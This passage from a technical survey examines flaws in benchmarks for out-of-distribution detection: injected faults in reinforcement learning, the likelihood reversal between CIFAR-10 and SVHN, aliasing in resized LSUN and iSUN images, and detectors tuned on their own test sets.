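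Hendrycks and Gimpel reply that it may be important to detect an unusual input even when it doesn't confuse the network much. That is reasonable if the alarm has a use besides preventing errors, such as alerting a technician to a failing microphone. The right test therefore depends on how the alarm is used. If it is meant to prevent errors, the test should report the classifier's accuracy at each level of distortion and check whether the detector flags the inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

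In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues measured how accurate classifiers were at each severity of distortion and how well their predicted probabilities matched that accuracy. Both got worse as the distortions grew stronger, whichever method they used to estimate uncertainty. Methods whose probabilities matched accuracy well on clean images often matched it poorly on distorted ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gave the best overall results on distorted images.

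Such results may not carry over to changes that nobody added on purpose. Taori, Dave and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They found that robustness to artificial distortions often brought little or no robustness to natural changes, such as those between separately collected sets of photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) found more overlap when the natural change resembled the artificial one. For example, methods that helped with artificial blur also helped with naturally blurry photographs.

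Both studies concern classifier accuracy, not OOD detection, so they are only indirect evidence here. They suggest that a blur test is a reasonable stand-in for images from an out-of-focus camera, but a poor one for images from a new hospital or country.

### Injected faults in reinforcement learning

Artificial distortions are still common where real examples of failure are scarce. *OOD-RL-Bench* uses them to test detectors for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. It demonstrates this in LunarLander, a simple simulation in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. At every step the agent receives eight numbers, including the craft's position, speed and tilt.

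The researchers fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs of a trained agent, then tested them on 20 runs for each of nine faults. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault began a third of the way through. The researchers added five of the faults to the readings after recording them. The other four acted on the simulation itself, so the agent had to respond to them.

| Fault | What changes | AUROC of the best detector |
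|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random noise in every reading | 99.9% |
| Sensor dropout | Some readings become zero | 99.8% |
| Broken correlations | Some readings are out of order | 99.9% |
| Regime switch | Readings shift and vary more | 99.7% |
| Dynamics scaling | Every movement is larger | 92.7% |
| Stuck actuator | An old engine command repeats | 91.9% |
| Gradual drift | Movements slowly become larger | 86.9% |
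| Observation delay | Readings are up to ten steps old | 69.7% |
| Engine-dependent scaling | Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | 63.6% |

Detecting random noise, the most familiar artificial distortion, is practically solved in this test. Delayed readings are much harder to detect because each one is a normal reading that arrives late. A detector can detect the delay only by comparing the reading with earlier ones or with the agent's actions. A benchmark limited to sensor noise and dropout would not have revealed this weakness.

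Results also depend heavily on severity, so a single AUROC for an injected fault is hard to interpret unless the size of the fault is reported with it. For dynamics scaling, the researchers tested PEDM, a detector that predicts the next state from the current state and action and measures the prediction error, at different severities. When movements were 120% larger than normal, its AUROC was 92.7%, the figure in the table. When they were 15% larger, the mildest setting, it was 60.8%, which made this fault about as hard for PEDM to detect as the last one in the table.

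Detector scores can rise during a run even if nothing goes wrong, because a landing looks different from a descent. The benchmark therefore also compares faulty runs with normal runs at the same time steps. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, reached an average AUROC of 90.1% when the researchers compared scores after the start of a fault with scores before it, but the same comparison on runs without any fault gave 81.2%. When they compared faulty runs with normal runs at the same time steps, the detector's average fell to 53.9%, barely above guessing.

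These figures measure whether a detector recognises the fault, not whether the fault endangers the landing, so the dilemma over distorted images applies here too. They also don't show whether an alarm would come in time. PEDM had the highest average AUROC of the eight detectors, at 87.4%. But with its alarm threshold set at the highest score in a set of normal data, its alarm for dynamics scaling came on average 297 steps after the fault began, with only 334 steps left in the run. A detector based on simple statistics of recent readings had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM for this fault, 89.9%, but took only 27 steps to raise an alarm.

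## CIFAR-10 against house numbers: when the unfamiliar images score as more likely

Most of the detectors discussed so far rely on a classifier, which needs labelled training images, but a generative model needs no labels. It learns a probability distribution p(x) over images, and the value it assigns to an image is that image's likelihood. Training raises the likelihood of the training images. Because the total probability is fixed at 1, this should leave less for other kinds of images, so low likelihood looked like a natural sign of an OOD input. The idea goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop, which proposed fitting such a model alongside a classifier and refusing to classify any input whose likelihood is too low.

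Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that using likelihood to detect unfamiliar images fails on two datasets that no person would confuse. Models trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images.

### The reversal

They tested three kinds of generative model:

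- Glow, a "flow" model, turns an image into Gaussian noise through a chain of reversible functions. It computes the exact likelihood from that noise and from how much the functions stretch or squeeze the space of images.
- PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities.
- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, which gives an approximate likelihood.

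Researchers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, $-\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x)$, where D is the number of values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN). Lower numbers mean higher likelihood. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the averages were 3.386 for the training images, 3.464 for the CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 for the SVHN test images.

Bits per dimension also indicate how far a model could compress an image. A compression program built on this Glow would need about 1,330 bytes for an average CIFAR-10 test image and 917 bytes for an average house number. This makes the result less strange, since a simple image can take less space than a complicated one even if the program was designed for complicated ones.

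Nearly the whole range of SVHN likelihoods lay higher than CIFAR-10's, so a few unusual images don't explain the difference in averages. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an AUROC of 8.3% for their own Glow model on this pair, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

PixelCNN and the VAE showed the same reversal. It also appeared when Nalisnick and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST digits, or trained on CelebA (celebrity faces) and tested on SVHN. A Glow model trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN persisted throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed it.

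The problem disappeared when the datasets were swapped. A Glow model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers, so a benchmark that used only SVHN as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD would not have revealed the fault.

### The mean-and-variance account

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the reversal by the spread of the pixel values. They approximate the model's log-likelihood near a point $x_0$, the mean of both datasets. For training data $p^*$ and other data $q$ with covariances $\Sigma_{p^*}$ and $\Sigma_q$, the difference in average log-likelihood is then roughly

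$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

Near a peak, the log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction, so if two datasets have similar means, the one with the smaller variance gets a higher average log-likelihood. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar means, and SVHN varies less in all three colour channels. For a version of Glow that stretches space equally for all images, the formula predicts that SVHN will score higher, whatever parameter values the model learns. The researchers conclude that SVHN simply "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

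A Gaussian shows the effect exactly. Suppose the training data have mean 0 and variance 1 in each of D independent dimensions, and the model has learned this distribution perfectly. Its average log-likelihood per dimension, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), for data with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi)-\tfrac12\sigma^2$$

The expected log-likelihood per dimension is −1.419 nats for the training distribution and −1.044 nats for OOD data with a variance of 0.25. The difference is 0.375 nats per dimension, or 1,152 nats over 3,072 dimensions. The log-likelihood of training inputs has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so practically every OOD input scores as more likely and the AUROC is about 0%.

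If the model instead learns the narrower distribution, the average log-likelihood per dimension is −0.726 nats for its own data and −2.226 nats for data with variance 1, which is 1.5 nats lower. Low likelihood then detects the OOD data almost perfectly, as it did for the Glow trained on SVHN.

However, the difference in pixel variance is too small to explain the real gap on its own. In Nalisnick and colleagues' figures, SVHN's total variance is about 18% below CIFAR-10's. In the Gaussian example, that would produce a gap of about 0.13 bits per dimension, but the measured gap is 1.08. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the example treats pixels as independent, while real models learn to predict pixels from their neighbours, which is easier in a smooth image.

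### Correcting for complexity

Serrà and colleagues found that simple images generally score as more likely. Models trained on CIFAR-10 gave the highest likelihood to single-colour images, followed by the mostly black pictures of Omniglot, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the lowest to random noise. When they averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks of pixels, the likelihood rose until each image was a single colour.

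They measured complexity by compressing each image without loss in a standard format such as PNG and counting the bits per dimension, L(x). For the models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between L(x) and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96. Their corrected score subtracts the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood:

$$S(x)=-\tfrac1D\log_2 p(x)-L(x)$$

A high S means that the model needs many bits to encode an image that an ordinary compressor can make small. The table gives AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The middle column is a baseline with no trained model, in which a larger compressed size counts as stronger evidence that an image is OOD.

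| OOD images | Low likelihood | Large compressed size | Corrected score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 7.7% | 95.0% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 35.6% | 93.1% |
| CelebA | 62.1% | 41.4% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 48.3% | 73.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 54.8% | 71.6% |

The correction reverses the SVHN result but helps much less with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10. The 73.6% for CIFAR-100 also partly reflects the difference between images the model has trained on and images it hasn't, because Serrà and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 training images as the ID images. CIFAR-10's own test images reached 61.8% against them. With PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 was 53.5%, close to guessing.

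The result for SVHN also depends on the compressor and the size of the model. It was 78.7% with PNG, 97.4% with JPEG2000 and 95.0% with FLIF, a more recent format. The result fell to 76.5% with a smaller Glow model. JPEG2000, the best compressor for SVHN, did no better than guessing (49.3%) when Glow was trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST.

### Comparing two models

Another fix compares the likelihoods that two models give the same image. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needs 2.389 bits per dimension for house numbers, while the one trained on SVHN needs only 2.057. The CIFAR-10 model is worse at describing house numbers, but you can't tell this from its likelihoods alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayes' rule to explain that p(x) isn't enough because whether x is OOD depends on the ratio of p(x | OOD)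 to p(x).

Nobody knows p(x | OOD) in advance, so a substitute has to take its place. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a second "background" model on copies of the training data in which they had randomly replaced some of the values, often 10–20% of them. The replacements destroy most of the content but keep general statistics, such as how much of the picture is black. Their score is

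$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the ordinary model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model. If both describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels and only the content specific to the training data remains.

The AUROC for PixelCNN++ rose from 9.5% to 93.1% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 8.9% to 99.4% on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. For the SVHN test, Ren and colleagues chose the settings by using greyscale copies of CIFAR-10 images as stand-in OOD data. Nalisnick and colleagues had already shown that making images greyer raises their likelihood, so the stand-ins shared the statistical peculiarity that gives the house numbers high likelihoods.

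Ren and colleagues also built a more realistic test from bacterial DNA. They trained on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and used 60 classes discovered after 2016 as OOD. The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%, which was the best of the methods they compared but far below the results on images. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 94.2% on the Fashion-MNIST test but only 52.5% on the bacteria.

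### Testing for typicality

In the Gaussian example, the most likely input is the mean, but samples almost never land near it. With 3,072 dimensions and variance 1, nearly all of them lie in a thin shell about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$ units away. The OOD data, with variance 0.25, lie about 28 units from the mean, well inside the shell, so they have a high likelihood but are not typical of the model.

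This could explain why a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers even though it rates them as likely. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. They take a batch of M images and flag it if

$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|>\epsilon$$

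where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training images. They set ε so that about 99% of batches of held-out ID images pass.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image ones, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, it flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. Testing in batches also requires unfamiliar images to arrive together, so it is better suited to detecting that a camera has moved to a new location than to detecting a single odd photograph.

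The test could not work for a Glow model trained on CelebA. The likelihood distributions for faces and for CIFAR images peaked at almost the same value, and the average for the CIFAR images was closer to $\hat H$ than the average for new faces. Any threshold that flagged the CIFAR images would also have flagged the faces.

### Whether the repairs detect novelty

Flagging images with a *small* compressed size detects SVHN with an AUROC of 92.3%, close to the 95.0% of the corrected score. This rule uses no information about animals or vehicles, and a score that measures only smoothness also detects SVHN. A high result on this pair can therefore come from image statistics alone. On CIFAR-100, where compressed size doesn't help, the repairs achieve much less.

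Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, provide more direct evidence. They start from an exact identity for ID data P, OOD data Q and a model $P_\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log P_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log P_\theta]=D_{KL}(Q\|P_\theta)-D_{KL}(P\|P_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P)$$

For likelihood to work, the left side should be positive. $D_{KL}$ measures how much a distribution differs from the model, and H is entropy, which is low for simple, predictable data. In the Gaussian example, the mismatch between the OOD data and the model contributes +0.318 nats per dimension and the lower entropy of the OOD data contributes −0.693, which add up to the −0.375 found above. A perfect model doesn't help, because the entropies depend only on the data.

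Kim and Yoon then added slight random noise to the SVHN images, which raises their entropy. The AUROC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose from very low to nearly 100%. The images still showed house numbers, so their subject can't explain the change in ranking.

A working detector can't add noise only to the OOD images, since identifying them is its task. Kim and Yoon use a separate, pretrained network to compare each input with the training images, and add more noise the less similar it is. When they replaced the input with the noise alone, the method worked about as well. In that version, the pretrained network alone must be recognising unfamiliar images, while the flow model only measures how much noise it receives.

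The pair still has some value as a test. A detector that rates house numbers as more familiar than new CIFAR-10 photographs has a serious fault, which is harder to excuse because the two kinds of image look so different. But file size also separates the two sets, so success on the pair is weak evidence that a detector would notice a new kind of animal.

### A mismatch within SVHN

SVHN has another problem as a benchmark. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that its official training and test images come from different distributions. They compared random groups of 10,000 images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two sets differ in the features of a pretrained network. Two groups from the training set had a distance of 3.3, but a training group and a test group had a distance of 16.7. For CIFAR-10,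 both distances were 5.2.

The SVHN test images seem to be simpler than the training images. A diffusion model and a VAE trained on SVHN both assigned higher likelihoods to the test images than to the training images, although slightly lower ones would be expected. Mixing the training and test sets and splitting them again at random removed the discrepancy. Classifiers performed about equally well with either split, which may be why nobody had noticed the problem.

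The mismatch can distort OOD detection results in both directions. When SVHN is the ID set, its test images have unusually high likelihoods, so a likelihood detector can more easily tell them from OOD images. When SVHN is the OOD set, as in the CIFAR-10 test, the simpler test images probably make the reversal look somewhat worse than the training images would. The reversal also occurs on pairs without SVHN, such as Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, so the simpler test images can't explain the reversal itself.

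### Likelihood and diffusion models in 2025 and 2026

The reversal remains a problem for newer models. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025), a paper on scientific uses of AI, SVHN images again scored as more likely than CIFAR-10 images. The separation improved when the researchers kept only the CIFAR-10 images that a classifier had labelled correctly, but that selection requires the correct labels, which aren't available when a detector is in use.

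Better generative models don't reliably solve the problem either. Li and colleagues trained flow models of different sizes on CelebA and found that the models that gave faces higher likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution. In another experiment, they modelled the features of an ImageNet classifier with one Gaussian per class, and detection improved steadily as they made the model fit the in-distribution data worse. They also object that different definitions of typicality give different results, with no principled way to choose between them.

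Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, offer an alternative to likelihood. One adds noise to an image, lets the model remove it and measures the reconstruction error, which should be larger for unfamiliar images. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, compared this approach with diffusion-model likelihoods and with their own detector. DUO combines reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly the model's internal features react to small changes in the input. These are the AUROCs:

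| ID and OOD data | Likelihood | Likelihood corrected for complexity | Reconstruction error | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 54.5% | 54.0% | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 55.8% | 55.2% | 61.8% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 48.1% | 46.9% | 87.0% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 48.0% | 46.0% | 46.2% | 65.7% |

Here the likelihood performs close to chance on SVHN instead of strongly favoring the unfamiliar images, and the complexity correction that worked well for Glow makes no difference. The earlier paper *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity strongly affects diffusion models too, and reported good results with a different correction. A correction that works for one kind of model evidently doesn't necessarily work for another.

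Reconstruction error detects house numbers well but can fail for much the same reason as likelihood. Javid and colleagues show that the average error on OOD images minus the average error on ID images has two parts. One part reflects the mismatch between the distributions and is never negative. The other reflects how hard each kind of image is to denoise, and is negative when the OOD images are easier. If this negative part is larger than the mismatch, the OOD images have smaller errors on average. DUO reduces this problem, but its AUROC still ranges from 98.6% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN to 65.7% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

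Combining more measurements doesn't guarantee better detection than simple classifier scores. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, collected several measures of image difference at many noise levels of a diffusion model. With CIFAR-10 as ID and a mixture of altered CIFAR-10 images, butterflies and MNIST digits as OOD, their method's average AUROC was 82.6%, the same as MSP's. Their method was much better than MSP at identifying the kind of OOD image, which is rarely possible with a single likelihood value.

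## CIFAR-10 against shrunken scene photographs: detection from pixel statistics alone

Liang and colleagues assembled five OOD sets of photographs of rooms, streets and everyday objects to test ODIN, and other researchers soon adopted them. Very simple detectors with no knowledge of objects also do well on most of these sets. The sets look fairer than house numbers, which file size alone can separate from CIFAR-10, because their photographs contain about as much detail as CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

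### The test sets that came with ODIN

CIFAR images measure 32 × 32 pixels, so larger photographs have to shrink or lose most of their area. Liang and colleagues used three sources:

- TinyImageNet, with 10,000 test images from 200 ImageNet classes. One version contains a random 32 × 32 crop of each image, the other the whole image shrunk to that size.
- LSUN, with 10,000 test images of ten kinds of scene, such as classrooms, churches and bridges. It also has a cropped and a resized version.
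- iSUN, with 8,925 scene photographs from research on which parts of an image attract people's attention. It has only a resized version.

The table gives FPR95 for a DenseNet classifier, first with MSP and then with ODIN. The last column measures how much each set differs from CIFAR-100.

| OOD images | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier | Distance from CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% → 4.3% | 67.8% → 17.3% | 0.41 |
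| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% → 8.7% | 69.4% → 17.6% | 0.43 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.8% → 7.5% | 82.2% → 44.3% | 0.088 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6% → 3.8% | 83.3% → 44.0% | 0.12 |
| iSUN, resized | 37.2% → 6.3% | 84.8% → 49.5% | 0.11 |

In the paper's headline result, for CIFAR-10 and cropped TinyImageNet, the detector missed about one OOD image in three with MSP and about one in 23 with ODIN. However, ODIN's settings were chosen using a sample of the same OOD set. The gain was smaller with a 28-layer Wide ResNet, where FPR95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4%.

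The distance in the last column is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares the similarity of images within each set, V and W, with the similarity of images from different sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(V,W)=\operatorname{avg}\,k(v,v')+\operatorname{avg}\,k(w,w')-2\operatorname{avg}\,k(v,w),\qquad k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here k is close to 1 for two images with nearly the same pixel values and close to 0 for two very different ones. If the two sets have the same distribution, the MMD is about zero. By this measure, crops are further from CIFAR-100 than resized photographs are, probably because a crop shows only a fragment of a scene. ODIN also detected the crops much better. Liang and colleagues concluded that detection gets harder as the two datasets become more similar.

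The pattern is less clear for the CIFAR-10 classifier. Resized LSUN was the easiest of the five sets for ODIN and cropped LSUN the hardest, so pixel distance can't be the only factor. ODIN also helped far less when the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, which was drawn from the same large collection of small web images as CIFAR-10. FPR95 fell only from 57.1% to 47.2%. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, it barely changed, from 81.8% to 81.4%.

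### How faulty resizing leaves noise

Shrinking a photograph from 256 × 256 to 32 × 32 pixels replaces each 8 × 8 block with a single pixel. A good program averages the whole block, but a faulty one copies one pixel or blends a few. Neighbouring pixels in the small image then come from points eight pixels apart in the original, so leaves or brickwork turn into speckle, an error called aliasing. If fine detail varied independently from pixel to pixel, averaging 64 values would cut its standard deviation to an eighth, while copying one value would leave it unchanged.

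Common image libraries shrink pictures differently. Parmar (2022), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, used several of them to shrink a picture of a circle from 128 to 16 pixels across. The Python library PIL widened its averaging area to match the reduction. OpenCV and TensorFlow's default setting did not, and their circles showed aliasing.

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found artificial noise in the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet files that Liang and colleagues had released, and blamed a broken resizing operation. To find out how much the noise gives away, they built a detector that measures only how much neighbouring pixels differ. It adds up the squared differences over all pairs of neighbours, a quantity called total variation:

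$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal N}\left(x^{(i)}-x^{(j)}\right)^2$$

A row of pixels with the values 10, 12, 14 and 16 has a total variation of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. The same values in the order 10, 16, 12, 14 give 36 + 16 + 4 = 56. The smoothness score is the gap between an image's total variation and the average over the M training images:

$$s_{\text{smooth}}(x)=\left|\mathrm{TV}(x)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{TV}(x_m)\right|$$

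A large value counts as a sign that the image is OOD, whether it is unusually rough or unusually smooth.

Tack and colleagues then made new versions of both sets with a correct resizing operation. The table compares AUROCs on the old and new versions, with CIFAR-10 as ID. The rotation detector uses a network trained without class labels to recognise how far an image has been rotated. CSI, Tack and colleagues' own method, also trains without labels and learns to distinguish each image from other images and from rotated copies of itself.

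| OOD images | Smoothness score | MSP, ordinary classifier | Rotation detector | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, faulty | 95.7% | 90.7% | 89.2% | 97.5% |
| LSUN, corrected | 44.1% | 87.5% | 77.7% | 90.3% |
| ImageNet, faulty | 90.5% | 88.3% | 90.5% | 97.6% |
| ImageNet, corrected | 52.8% | 87.4% | 83.2% | 93.3% |
| SVHN | 85.9% | 88.6% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 85.8% | 79.0% | 89.2% |

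The smoothness score did better than MSP with a trained classifier on both faulty sets, but was close to guessing on the corrected ones. MSP dropped only 3.2 points on LSUN and 0.9 on ImageNet after the correction, so it seems to have depended little on the noise. The rotation detector dropped 11.5 and 7.3 points, which moved it from ahead of MSP to behind it on ImageNet.

The old and new sets also differ in more than resizing. The corrected LSUN set contains 1,000 photographs of each kind of scene, taken from LSUN's training images rather than its test images. The corrected ImageNet set uses a 30-class subset of ImageNet but leaves out four of those classes (airliner, ambulance, parking meter and schooner) because they overlap with CIFAR-10. The original used TinyImageNet's 200 classes, and Ahmed and Courville point out that these include kinds of dog, cat, frog and bird. Some of the change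 in the scores could therefore come from the choice of photographs.

*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) describes a cleaner experiment, which varied only the method used to shrink the original LSUN photographs. Nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies a single original pixel for each new one, produced the set most similar to the released one, and existing detectors had unusually low FPR95 on it. The researchers consider the results with smoother methods a better guide to true performance. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) reports a similar problem with linear interpolation, which blends a few neighbouring pixels. It caused severe aliasing that made the OOD images easy to detect, so the researchers switched to Lanczos resizing, a more elaborate method.

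It is less certain that the fault explains ODIN's advantage over MSP. On the faulty files, with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN raised AUROC from MSP's 95.4% to 99.2% on LSUN and from 94.1% to 98.5% on TinyImageNet. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Cho, Seol and Lee, 2021) tested both scores on the corrected sets, where ODIN reached 83.2% on LSUN and 87.7% on ImageNet, slightly below MSP's 84.3% and 88.0%. But these tests used a ResNet-34, and with that network ODIN also did worse than MSP on SVHN, whose images are already 32 × 32 pixels. The change of network may therefore account for much of the difference.

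### A detector that treats each pixel separately

Ahmed and Courville had tested an even simpler detector in 2019. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images, one colour channel at a time, and treated images with low likelihood as OOD. If all the pixels in a channel share one mixture, the log-likelihood is

$$\log p(x)=\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\log\sum_{k=1}^{3}\pi_{ck}\,\mathcal N\left(x_{ci};\mu_{ck},\sigma_{ck}^2\right)$$

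where $x_{ci}$ is the value of pixel i in colour channel c, and $\pi_{ck}$ is the weight of the k-th Gaussian in that channel. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph would destroy everything recognisable in it but leave this number unchanged.

The table compares their average precision with the figures Liang and colleagues reported for DenseNet, treating OOD images as the positives in both cases. Guessing would give about 50% on the full test sets.

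| OOD images | Pixel mixture | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.8% | 93.8% | 99.1% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.0% | 92.4% | 98.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1% | 93.1% | 97.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| iSUN, resized | 99.2% | 93.1% | 98.8% |

The pixel mixture did better than MSP on four of the five sets and slightly better than ODIN on all three resized ones. Faulty resizing may be part of the reason, because averaging pulls pixel values towards the middle of the range, while copying single pixels keeps the extremes. Tack and colleagues didn't examine iSUN, but its result resembles those of the other two resized sets. Resizing is a less likely explanation for cropped TinyImageNet, since cropping involves no averaging. Its fragments of photographs apparently have unusual pixel values for other reasons.

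The exception is cropped LSUN. Ahmed and Courville looked at the images and found that most were patches of nearly uniform colour and texture, like a small square cut from a photograph of a wall. Their pixel values vary little, so they receive a high likelihood, just as house numbers do from generative models. An equally crude rule, which counts an image as OOD if it contains few edges, detected these patches with an average precision of about 87.5%. That rule would probably fail on the resized sets, where speckle adds edges, so anyone using it would have to know beforehand which kind of OOD image to expect.

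The pixel mixture failed when Ahmed and Courville removed one CIFAR-10 class at a time from training and used it as the OOD data. Its average precision over the ten classes was 11.2%, where guessing would give 10%. The fall from 99% looks larger than it is because the chance level is lower on this test, but the detector still went from nearly perfect to barely better than guessing. MSP reached 34.9% on the same test, and ODIN reached 36.6%.

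The smoothness score and the pixel mixture succeed on these second-dataset tests, which proves that a detector can pass them without recognising any object, though other high-scoring detectors may not pass them that way. MSP kept most of its AUROC on the corrected sets, where the smoothness score was useless, and it clearly beat the pixel mixture on held-out classes, so a classifier's outputs must contain some information that these crude statistics miss. But we can't tell how much of that information a detector uses from a high score on the resized sets alone.

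Correct resizing removes one shortcut, but others may remain. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes networks trained to identify which collection of web photographs an image came from. The researchers shrank each image to 224 × 224 pixels, enlarged it again and subtracted the original, which left only the distortions from resizing. The network ConvNeXt V2 identified the source of 88.5% of these residual images, compared with 84.2% of the normal ones. The networks had training examples from every collection, which an OOD detector usually lacks, so the result shows only that images carry traces of their source that a network can use.

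### How long the resized sets stayed in use

Researchers kept using the files because they were convenient. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019) used the resized TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN images exactly as Liang and colleagues released them. Even *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), a critical study which found that detector rankings change from dataset to dataset, used the resized TinyImageNet and LSUN sets a year after Tack and colleagues had described the fault. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for LSUN (r) for OOD Detection* still recommends resized LSUN for benchmarks and credits the OOD version to Liang, Li and Srikant.

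At least five papers from the first three months of 2026 test on both iSUN and resized LSUN. *DAVIS* (2026) and *Catalyst* (2026) list them among "six common OOD datasets", and *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) includes them in what it calls the standard test suite. The others are *Halt the Hallucination* (2026) and *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026). Some of these results may be free of the fault, because "resized LSUN" could also refer to photographs shrunk again with better software. Other researchers have stopped using iSUN and LSUN. For example, the CIFAR-10 benchmark in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, MNIST, SVHN, textures and Places365 instead.

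The results depend heavily on which scene photographs are used. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *DAVIS*, ODIN had an FPR95 of 7.1% on resized LSUN and 9.8% on iSUN, but 38.7% on Places365, which also consists of scenes. Stoica and colleagues report a similar gap for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Replacing MSP with ODIN lowered FPR95 on iSUN from 51.1% to 35.5% but raised it on Places365 from 56.7% to 59.7%. The better version of their own detector reached 0.4% on iSUN and 35.5% on Places365. The datasets contain different photographs, so resizing need not be the cause of the gap.

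Including an easy set improves the average, as it does with artificial images. In that CIFAR-100 test, the detector of Stoica and colleagues has an average FPR95 of 13.8% over the four OOD sets. Without iSUN, its average would be 18.2%, still far below the 59.0% for MSP on the other three sets.

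## Detectors tuned on the dataset they are tested on

Many detectors have adjustable settings, and researchers have often chosen them using images from the test dataset. ODIN needs a temperature T and a pixel shift ε. Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 random images from each OOD dataset, tried ten temperatures and 21 sizes of shift on them, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They reported results on the remaining images. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ε ranged from 0.0018 for resized LSUN to 0.0038 for cropped LSUN, so they tested a slightly different version of the detector on each dataset.

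The Mahalanobis detector has more to tune. It computes a score $S_\ell(x)$ at each of several layers and adds them up with weights:

$$S(x)=\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, S_\ell(x)$$

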